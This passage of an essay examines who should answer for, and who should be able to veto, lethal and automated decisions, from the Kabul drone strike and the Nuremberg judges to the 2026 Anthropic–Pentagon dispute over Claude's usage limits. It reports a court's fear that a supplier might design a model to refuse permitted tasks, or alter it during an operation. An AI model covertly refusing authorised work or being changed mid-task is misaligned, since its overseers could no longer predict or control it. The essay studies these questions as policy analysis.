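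On 29 August 2021, analysts followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours. They were expecting another attack after a bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days earlier. They mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a militant and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. A drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

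Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He found mistakes caused by confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Two senior commanders then recommended no punishments, and in December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice.

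The military's different treatment of the two cases makes some sense, because investigators found that people at Kunduz had broken rules and that those in Kabul had followed them. But if following the procedure is a complete defence, somebody should answer for the procedure. Said recommended adding people to challenge the team's assumptions. Thompson would ask who had been responsible for noticing that the team lacked them.

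The Pentagon first defended the Kabul strike and admitted the mistake only after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. A military that investigates itself may well reach the right answer, but the families had to rely on outsiders to question the strike.

### Lawyers and officials who said yes

The clearest case of a final reviewer facing criminal punishment comes from the Justice Case, the 1947 Nuremberg trial of German judges, prosecutors and officials of the Reich Ministry of Justice. Herbert Klemm, an under secretary at the ministry, ruled on pleas for mercy, including some from prisoners condemned under the Night and Fog decree. Under that decree, Germany secretly seized suspected resisters in occupied countries and told their families nothing. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal recorded that Klemm admitted ruling on Night and Fog pleas and refusing every one.

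The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found Klemm guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life imprisonment. His refusals of mercy were only part of the case, because the tribunal also found that he had approved, in substance, the transfer of prison inmates to the Gestapo to be killed. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that refusing mercy alone makes someone a war criminal.

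Franz Schlegelberger, the ministry's former acting minister, argued that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned, an excuse that Thompson rejects. The tribunal did not accept it and gave him a life sentence too. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1948) record ten convictions and four acquittals. They describe the essential charge as conscious participation in an organised system of cruelty, which is far more than a tired official does by misreading a file.

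The American inquiry into the "torture memos" applied a lower standard, professional discipline. In 2002 John Yoo and Jay Bybee, lawyers at the Justice Department, signed or drafted opinions that allowed the CIA to use methods such as waterboarding. According to JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010), the department's ethics office concluded in 2009 that both had committed professional misconduct, Yoo intentionally and Bybee by recklessly disregarding his duty to give independent advice.

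Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, overruled the ethics office's finding on behalf of the department's leadership. He thought the office had not applied a clear standard of misconduct. He accepted that the legal analysis was seriously flawed, but called it "poor judgment" rather than bad faith. However, Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010) reports that he found Yoo's case a "close question". Margolis also refused to refer the men to the state bars, which could have revoked their licences, according to Government Accountability Project's *GAP Senate Judiciary Committee Testimony* (2010).

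Margolis had a fair point about standards, since it is wrong to discipline someone under a rule that nobody had defined in advance. But the result was a responsibility gap, even though no learning machine was involved. The interrogators could say that government lawyers had approved their methods, and the lawyers could say that they had only given advice. The Justice Department had also announced that it would not prosecute anyone who stayed within that advice in good faith. An army could create another gap by letting a commander rely on software, the software's supplier rely on the commander's review, and a lawyer assess only the general policy.

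### Why judges can't normally be sued

In 1971 a mother in Indiana asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda Spitler. He signed the petition the same day, without holding a hearing, appointing a lawyer for the girl or notifying her. Doctors told her they were removing her appendix. She learned the truth years later, after marrying and trying to have children, and sued.

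The Supreme Court ruled for Judge Stump in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). It held that a judge is immune from damages for a judicial act, even a mistaken or malicious one, unless he acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Stump's court had general powers and no law expressly forbade him to hear the petition, so the exception did not apply.

Judges are immune from lawsuits because almost every judgment disappoints somebody. If the losing side could sue, a judge might favour whoever was richer or more likely to sue, and trials would never end. A party who thinks the judge was wrong can appeal instead. This is a good argument for most cases, but immunity is hardest to defend when the act is irreversible and the victim has no chance to object. The argument failed here because Linda Spitler couldn't appeal against an order she didn't know about, and no appeal could have undone the operation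 afterwards.

Immunity from damages doesn't protect a judge from removal or from criminal charges such as bribery. The Justice Case tribunal did not let the defendants rely on it at all, reasoning that the doctrine exists to protect independent courts and has never prevented the prosecution of a judge for misconduct in office.

Parole boards in the United States have similar protection. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that shielded officials who had paroled a man who killed a 15-year-old girl five months later. Federal appeal courts have also protected board members from suits by prisoners they refused to release. Without some protection, a board has a reason to refuse parole, because newspapers report it when a released prisoner kills someone, but a prisoner who is kept in can never prove that he would have lived peacefully.

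The law can't remove that pressure entirely. In 2018 the High Court in London quashed the Parole Board's decision to release John Worboys, a taxi driver who had attacked many women, because the panel had not looked far enough into allegations beyond his convictions. The board's chairman, Nick Hardwick, who hadn't sat on the panel, resigned after the justice secretary told him to go.

### When a score counts as the decision

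All these rules assume that it is clear who made the decision. This was disputed in a German case involving SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

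European data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is such a decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

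The judges wanted to avoid a loophole. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA.

The ruling also weakens the defence that a person signed at the end. If a bank clerk could reject the score but almost never does, the score still counts as the decision. The court did not say what percentage of scores a clerk must follow for this to apply. To prove that its staff make the decisions, a lender could show that they use other evidence and sometimes change the result because of it. The ruling doesn't apply to air strikes, because EU data-protection law does not cover national defence.

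The EU's AI Act places responsibility for human oversight mainly on organisations. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers, the people or bodies that use a system professionally, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that fail to do so can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

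An employee who reviews the output isn't the deployer, so the act doesn't make her liable to a fine for missing an error. Her employer might still dismiss or discipline her under national law. A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic program is both deployer and reviewer, and has nobody to pass the duty to.

It makes sense to give the employer this duty, since the employer sets the caseload. But it is hard to prove whether the employer has met it. An employer can show a training certificate and a job description that mentions authority, even when everyone in the office knows that overruling the system leads to an awkward meeting.

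Htin argues that when someone is injured, courts should presume the developer negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard. He cites the EU's new Product Liability Directive as a model. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and can require a court to presume that a complex product caused the damage. Htin omits that the claimant must still show that the product likely caused it.

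### Punishing everyone who signed

The Tang Code, a Chinese legal code from 653, had unusually exact rules for dividing blame among officials who handled the same case. It sorted those in one office into four grades: the chief, his deputy, the official who decided the case, and the clerk. If they made an honest mistake, the official who started it received the heaviest punishment, and the punishment for the others dropped by one degree with each grade of distance from him.

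An official who wrongly condemned a prisoner on purpose suffered the prisoner's punishment. If he did so by mistake, the code reduced it by three degrees. For a death sentence, that left two and a half years of penal servitude, which officials could often avoid by giving up rank or paying a fine. The four officials would then face these terms:

| Official | If the error began with the clerk | If the error began with the chief |
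| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk | 2½ years | 1 year |
| Deciding official | 2 years | 1½ years |
| Deputy | 1½ years | 2 years |
| Chief | 1 year | 2½ years |

A superior office that reviewed the case and missed the mistake was also liable, with a further reduced penalty. Reviewers were therefore always liable for errors they signed off on, but their penalty was lighter than that of the person who had made the error.

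Two other rules depended on whether the harm could still be repaired. The punishment fell by another degree if the sentence had not yet been carried out. And if an official reported a mistake before the wrong sentence was carried out, neither he nor his colleagues were punished, so nobody had a reason to keep a colleague quiet.

The code punished mistakes in both directions, but not equally. Wrongly releasing a prisoner by mistake reduced the penalty by five degrees instead of three, which for a capital crime left a year and a half. Suppose that an official cares only about his own punishment, and that either mistake is equally likely to come to light. If the prisoner is guilty with probability p, condemning him risks 2.5(1 − p) years and releasing him risks 1.5p years. The official would condemn whenever

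p > 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5) = 0.625

This is a poor standard for deciding whether to kill someone. The same calculation applies to any reviewer. If she faces a penalty F for a wrongful approval and G for a wrongful refusal, her self-interested threshold for approval is F/(F + G). For this to match the threshold H/(H + B) used for strikes, the penalties must be in the same proportion as the harms. They must also account for how often each error is detected. If wrongful approvals are detected ten times as often as wrongful refusals, equal penalties make her expected penalty for a wrongful approval ten times as large.

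Modern China has revived part of the old approach. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2015, judges are responsible for life for the quality of the cases they handle. They are liable if they deliberately break the law, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. A reversal doesn't count against them if it came from new evidence, a change in the law or a reasonable difference over how to read it. When a case goes to the court's internal committee, the judges who heard it are responsible for the facts they report, and committee members are responsible for their own opinions and votes.

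Actual punishments can still be mild. In 2016 the authorities penalised 27 officials over the wrongful execution of Hugjiltu, most of them with warnings or demerits.

A judge who fears lifelong blame can also send difficult cases to the committee. He Xin's *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012) studied one such committee in a lower court before the new rules and found that judges and committee members each used the other to avoid blame. The 2015 division of responsibility was partly meant to stop this, but committee members who are accountable for their votes still vote without having heard the witnesses.

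### Judging the result or the method

Expecting to answer for a decision can make people more careful, but it matters what they expect to answer for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) put students in a simple flight simulator with a computer that alerted them to problems and was sometimes wrong. Students told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias and checked the computer against the instruments more often. Telling students they would answer for other parts of the task did not help in the same way.

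The effect was weaker among professionals. In an earlier experiment by the same group, experienced pilots did no better when researchers told them they would have to account for their performance, but those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer mistakes. Pilots do a dangerous job every day and may already feel responsible, so an extra warning may add little.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and found that it often makes judgement worse. People who know what their boss thinks tend to agree, and people who have already made a decision spend their effort defending it. People think more carefully when they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know, and who cares about how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

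This would count against asking a strike's approver to justify herself to a general who wants more strikes, and in favour of judging reviewers on their methods. But Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) later randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those judged on whether their forecasts came true were more accurate than those judged on how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. People judged on both had some of each advantage.

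The forecasters made many predictions and soon learned whether they were right, but a reviewer of strikes makes fewer decisions and may never find out. Suppose that careful reviewers are wrong in 4 per cent of approvals and careless ones in 10 per cent. If an army punished every reviewer with a bad result, then after 20 approvals each it would, on average, punish 56 per cent of the careful reviewers and miss 12 per cent of the careless ones.

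Strikes against individual reviewers should therefore depend mostly on how they review decisions. Results are more useful for judging the organisation, which handles thousands of cases and can test its reviewers with planted errors.

### What a fair rule needs

A fair rule would blame a reviewer for an error only as far as she could have prevented it. That requires several things.

The reviewer needs **authority**, because her approval didn't cause the act if her refusal would not have stopped it. An adviser without a veto should answer for the quality of her advice and for any objection she withheld. The reviewer also needs enough **time**, judged by how long a competent person takes to do the check. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name could have caught very little. Finally, she needs **information** that could contradict the system. The headquarters at Bagram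 had such information, but the Houston reviewers, who had only transcripts, mostly did not.

A **record of reasons** makes it possible to judge a reviewer's method later. She should keep one for approvals as well as refusals, and include what she checked, what she couldn't check and how many other files she had that day. The record also protects her if a sensible decision turns out badly.

Finally, the reviewer needs **protection for refusal**. If refusing may end her career, her approval is weak evidence of what she believed. Judges get this protection through immunity, which is too broad for most reviewers because it also covers those who don't read the file. It would be enough to bar any penalty for a refusal made honestly and with reasons, even if the target was genuine. The Tang rule on reporting mistakes is also worth copying. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who promptly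 report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty.

When one of these is missing, responsibility should pass to whoever could have supplied it. If the caseload left 20 seconds for each file, the officer who set it has to answer. If the software and the reviewer used the same bad map, whoever decided that one map was enough has to answer. Crootof and colleagues make a related argument when they advise lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just adding a person to it.

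A reviewer who had everything she needed to check a decision but didn't check it is negligent. A reviewer who approved a military strike knowing that the target was a school should face a criminal court. Sometimes a decision will be wrong even though everyone did their job well. Punishing someone would then be unjust, but the state still owes the victims' families an explanation and compensation.

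Organisations might respond by providing all this only on paper, with a nominal ten minutes for each file and a yearly training video. Safety investigators can check for this by asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. An army can measure the answer by planting errors in the cases its reviewers check. If 80 out of 100 trained reviewers miss the same error under the usual workload, dismissing the one who missed it before a real strike would leave the next reviewer just as likely to miss it.

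## Who should hold the final power to confirm or to veto?

Who should hold the final power depends on the decision. A commander on the spot is the best choice when the decision must be made in seconds and the possible harm is limited. An elected leader should decide the few acts that commit a whole country, and an independent panel suits slow decisions about one person's life. A lawyer should be able to forbid an unlawful act but not to order a lawful one. If an act would be catastrophic and can wait, several people should have to agree to it. The company that supplies an AI system is a poor judge of single operations, but it has a better claim to decide which uses to sell the system for.

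### Five tests

1. Legitimacy: the public has given this person or body the right to make such decisions.
2. Knowledge: the holder can learn the facts of the case, including those the proposal leaves out.
3. Independence: the holder gains nothing from the act and doesn't depend on people who want it.
4. Time: the holder can examine the case before the act is due.
5. Answerability: someone can make the holder explain the decision, and can respond if it was a bad one.

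The tests conflict. The people who know most about a strike usually planned it, and they want it to go ahead. A judge is independent partly because few people can punish her, which also makes her less answerable. Knowledge and time should come first, because a reviewer who can't understand the case won't catch its errors, however legitimate she is.

| Holder | Strongest on | Weakest on | Suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
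| Commander on the spot | Knowledge, time | Independence | Urgent acts within limits set in advance |
| Elected leader | Legitimacy | Knowledge, time | Starting a war, using nuclear weapons |
| Legal officer with a binding opinion | Independence from the commander | Legitimacy outside questions of law | Protected sites, detention |
| Independent panel | Independence | Time | Death sentences, approval of new weapons |
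| Several people who must all agree | Independence, if they have different superiors | Time | Catastrophic acts that can wait |
| The AI's supplier | Knowledge of the system | Legitimacy, knowledge of the case | Refusing whole classes of use in advance |

### Commanders and elected leaders

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He let them fire, but they hit the wrong location, and a bullet and a ricochet wounded two Rangers.

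The argument for letting the commander on the spot decide is that nobody else has both the knowledge and the time. Ramos could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices, which a distant headquarters could not. But a commander whose men are in danger has a strong reason to see a threat, and reports that agree may come from tired people who have all heard the same intercepts. Moving the decision to headquarters wouldn't have solved this, since headquarters would have relied on the same reports. Ramos was also answerable, because he immediately told his own commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The better remedy is to limit what such a commander may approve, for example by excluding strikes on buildings in a town.

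Elected leaders have the best claim to legitimacy because voters can remove them. They can also weigh consequences that no field commander sees, such as a wider war. But they have little time. A president who spent two hours a day on strikes and ten minutes on each file could review 12 a day, which is 6 per cent of the total if the armed forces proposed 200. The president can solve that problem by reserving the power to decide a few grave classes of cases and setting rules for the rest.

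A leader is harder to make independent, because the leader is often the person who wants the action. In that case the leader's approval is not a check, and someone else has to review the decision. This is the reasoning behind the plan to have other officials certify an order for the first use of nuclear weapons.

### Lawyers, panels and unanimous groups

A legal officer whose opinion binds the commander, as in Israel, can stop an unlawful strike. Critics object that an unelected lawyer may lose a battle by reading the law too cautiously. A quick appeal to a more senior lawyer would reduce that risk. The commander may also treat the lawyer's approval as permission and stop thinking, much as CIA interrogators relied on the torture memos. The lawyer's veto should therefore bind the commander, but if she approves a strike, the commander should still decide whether to carry it out and take the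 blame if that decision is bad.

A lawyer's veto works best on questions with a fairly definite legal answer, such as whether a building is a hospital that still has legal protection. It works less well on the question of whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage, because lawyers have no special skill in estimating that advantage.

An independent panel can judge a case without having to defend its own earlier decision. China's provincial judges lacked that freedom when they reviewed death sentences that their own courts had upheld. Panels are slow, though, and a panel that sees only a file will miss what the file leaves out. Its members may also be so well protected that they answer to nobody. Fixed terms, published reasons and a power to call witnesses would help with the last two problems but add more delay. That delay does little harm when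 the prisoner is already in a cell or the weapon is still in development.

Requiring several people to agree is most useful as a protection against pressure. Suppose a leader pushes three officials to approve an unjustified act, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If they all owe their jobs to the leader, and so all refuse or all give way together, that chance can be as low as 30 per cent. Who appoints the officials therefore matters more than how many there are.

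The same rule lets any one member block a justified act, perhaps because he is timid or someone has bribed him. An enemy can also stop the group from approving anything by killing one member. Named deputies reduce that danger, but they don't prevent a member from wrongly blocking an act. The rule is therefore worth having only when a wrongful approval would be far worse than a wrongful refusal, as with a nuclear first strike or the publication of a very dangerous model's weights.

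### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, which supplied it with AI, of trying to take the final power for itself. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms of use. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

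In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it.

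Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about legitimacy. Hegseth said the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives", and that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that a hostile supplier might alter its model during an operation. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

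If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the uses than about who could prohibit them. But "human involvement" is a weak promise, because a person who launches a drone that picks its own targets is still involved, and because the Pentagon can change its policy after signing a contract.

### A contract term or an approval role?

A supplier can refuse in advance to sell its product for a class of uses, or it can review individual operations. Refusing in advance is like a manufacturer warning that a vehicle isn't safe on ice. Reviewing individual operations would make the supplier a final reviewer, and it would do badly on the five tests because it is unelected, can't see the intelligence, and might be unreachable when a decision is needed.

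Michael accused Anthropic of seeking the second kind of power, an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

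If Michael's account of the meeting is right, Anthropic made its position worse by trying to be flexible. A flat ban gives the supplier no part in any operation, but if exceptions can be granted by telephone, a company executive has to confirm each operation that needs one. A supplier that wants to allow exceptions should write them into the contract.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said the agreement reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract language that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each target, so that clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already sets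 for itself. OpenAI also kept its own technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won a customer from his company.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

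On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority held that the law depends on what a company does, not on its motives. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the court that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

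Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is the kind of risk the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). It supports her view that a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about, but not around sabotage. It supports the majority's that a buyer can't easily test every way in which a model might refuse an order. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry applies to other companies' models too.

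Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision appears to be public as of early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

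Neither court decided whether a supplier should have a say in how an army uses AI. A supplier's contract limits protect the public only as long as the army needs that supplier. If another company accepts "all lawful uses", the army can give the work to that company instead, so a legislature that wants the limit has to pass it as law.

### The case against a final human review

All these candidates would review the act just before it happens. Michael Santoro, a management professor, disputes that anyone should, in an article for Modern War Institute. He accepts that human oversight can work in traffic management or routine policing, where people can see errors and revisit decisions. In combat, he argues, there is little time and little information, and a wrong decision may be final. He concludes that late human overrides are least reliable in the situations where people most want them.

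Any system has to balance two errors, missing a real threat and attacking a harmless person. Santoro's main argument is that doctrine, law and political leaders should set that balance in advance, because frightened soldiers will each set it differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was drifting, instead of second-guessing decisions about individual targets. Responsibility would extend to engineers who ignored known faults and to officials who bought a system without proper checks.

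Santoro is right about the threshold. How to weigh the harm of a wrong strike against the value of a right one is a question of policy, and the answer shouldn't vary with who is on duty. But no policy can settle in advance how likely a particular strike is to be right, since a soldier may learn something the designers didn't know.

When errors kill, monitoring for drift also has the weakness that people usually have to die before it can detect a fault. Suppose a system is normally wrong in 2 per cent of strikes and a hidden fault raises this to 10 per cent. Fifty strikes would then include, on average, five wrong ones instead of one, and monitoring would detect the increase only if somebody had established which strikes were wrong. A strange pattern in the system's proposals might give earlier warning. A final review tries to stop each wrong strike before it kills anyone.

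Ramos, writing for the same institute, defends human judgement despite his own mistake. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that AI can calculate probabilities but can't judge intent. He would have welcomed a system in 2009 that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, as long as a person made the decision. His claim that machines can't judge intent at all is the weakest part of the case. Experiments are needed to show whether software or a tired platoon leader interprets the scene more accurately, and the answer may change as software improves.

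The Red Cross argues that, however accurate a weapon is, people must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, because the law of war binds people. It also considers it wrong for a sensor to trigger someone's death when no human has considered that person. Santoro could answer that a commander makes the legal judgements when she sets the rules and launches the weapon. The disagreement is then about how far ahead anyone can make those judgements. A commander could plausibly make them an hour ahead over an empty sea, but not a week ahead over a city, where a school may reopen in the meantime.

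Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) add in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that accountability has long deterred people from causing harm. A machine can't fear punishment, though Santoro's engineers can. Still, an engineer who finished the software three years ago probably feels less pressure to be careful than an officer about to sign.

### What makes human control meaningful?

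The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to distinguish real control from a person pressing a button. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it. For example, if a child's presence is a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when a child is present. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

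An officer who approves names after 20 seconds each may satisfy neither the tracking nor the tracing condition. If he would approve a name whether or not the evidence was sound, the system isn't tracking the facts. If he doesn't know how often the software is wrong, his signature doesn't satisfy tracing. A drone that attacks tanks in an empty desert and avoids civilians could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, if its commander understood it well. The theory therefore supports Santoro's emphasis on design more than the theory's use as a slogan suggests, though it sets a demanding standard for the design.

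It also leaves hard questions open. A commander may want speed while the legislature wants fewer civilian deaths, and the tracking condition doesn't by itself determine whose reasons should take priority. The tracing condition may be impossible to meet for a model whose behaviour even its makers can't predict. DiNapoli still prefers this standard to "the loop" for choosing and attacking targets, because it covers control at several stages. He thinks the Pentagon already applies it in a disjointed form.

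### A machine that may stop an act but never start one

Another arrangement would give a machine a veto. A human would have to approve every strike, and software could block a strike but never order one. This is appealing because a wrong strike is irreversible, while a blocked one can often go ahead later.

Before the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, staff at Bagram failed to match the target with their list of protected sites in the minute they had. A program with an accurate list could have made the match and blocked the shot almost at once, without having to make any judgement about the war.

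Suppose a machine with a veto blocks 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of right ones. In the earlier strike example, where p = 0.95 and H = 19B, its veto is well worth having. For each proposal, it avoids an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.9 × 19B, or about 0.86B, and loses 0.95 × 0.1 × B, or about 0.10B, by blocking right acts. The veto is much less attractive when refusing leads to deaths.

An air-defence crew using the same machine might see an object on the radar that is equally likely to be a missile heading for a town or a harmless drone. If shooting down the drone is only a tenth as bad as stopping the missile is good, the machine avoids 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1B, or 0.045B, of harm by blocking shots at drones, but loses 0.5 × 0.1 × B, or 0.05B, of benefit by blocking shots at missiles. It therefore does slightly more harm than good, even though its accuracy is the same. The same problem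 arises when soldiers under fire call for air support and the software blocks it.

"Stopping" is also harder to define than it sounds, because a machine that is only allowed to stop things could still switch off a hospital's power or a city's air defences. The machine should therefore be allowed only to return a system to a state that people have agreed in advance is safe. If no such state exists, as when a missile is already on its way, the machine shouldn't have a veto.

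The 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions doesn't let software veto on its own either, because it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. It does so with good reason, since an enemy who learned to trigger an automatic veto could disarm the country without firing a shot. Similarly, an enemy on a battlefield could protect a missile launcher by painting a red cross on it if he knew the software would then refuse every strike.

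A human must therefore be able to override the machine in some cases, but if that takes only a single click, people will soon do it by habit. For a planned strike, the machine's stop could hold until a second officer, who didn't propose the attack, gave written reasons for lifting it. For air defence, the machine should only warn. The army should also write and test the list of things that trigger a stop. If the supplier trains the model to refuse certain orders and the army doesn't know which, the supplier holds part of the veto, which is what the majority in Washington feared.
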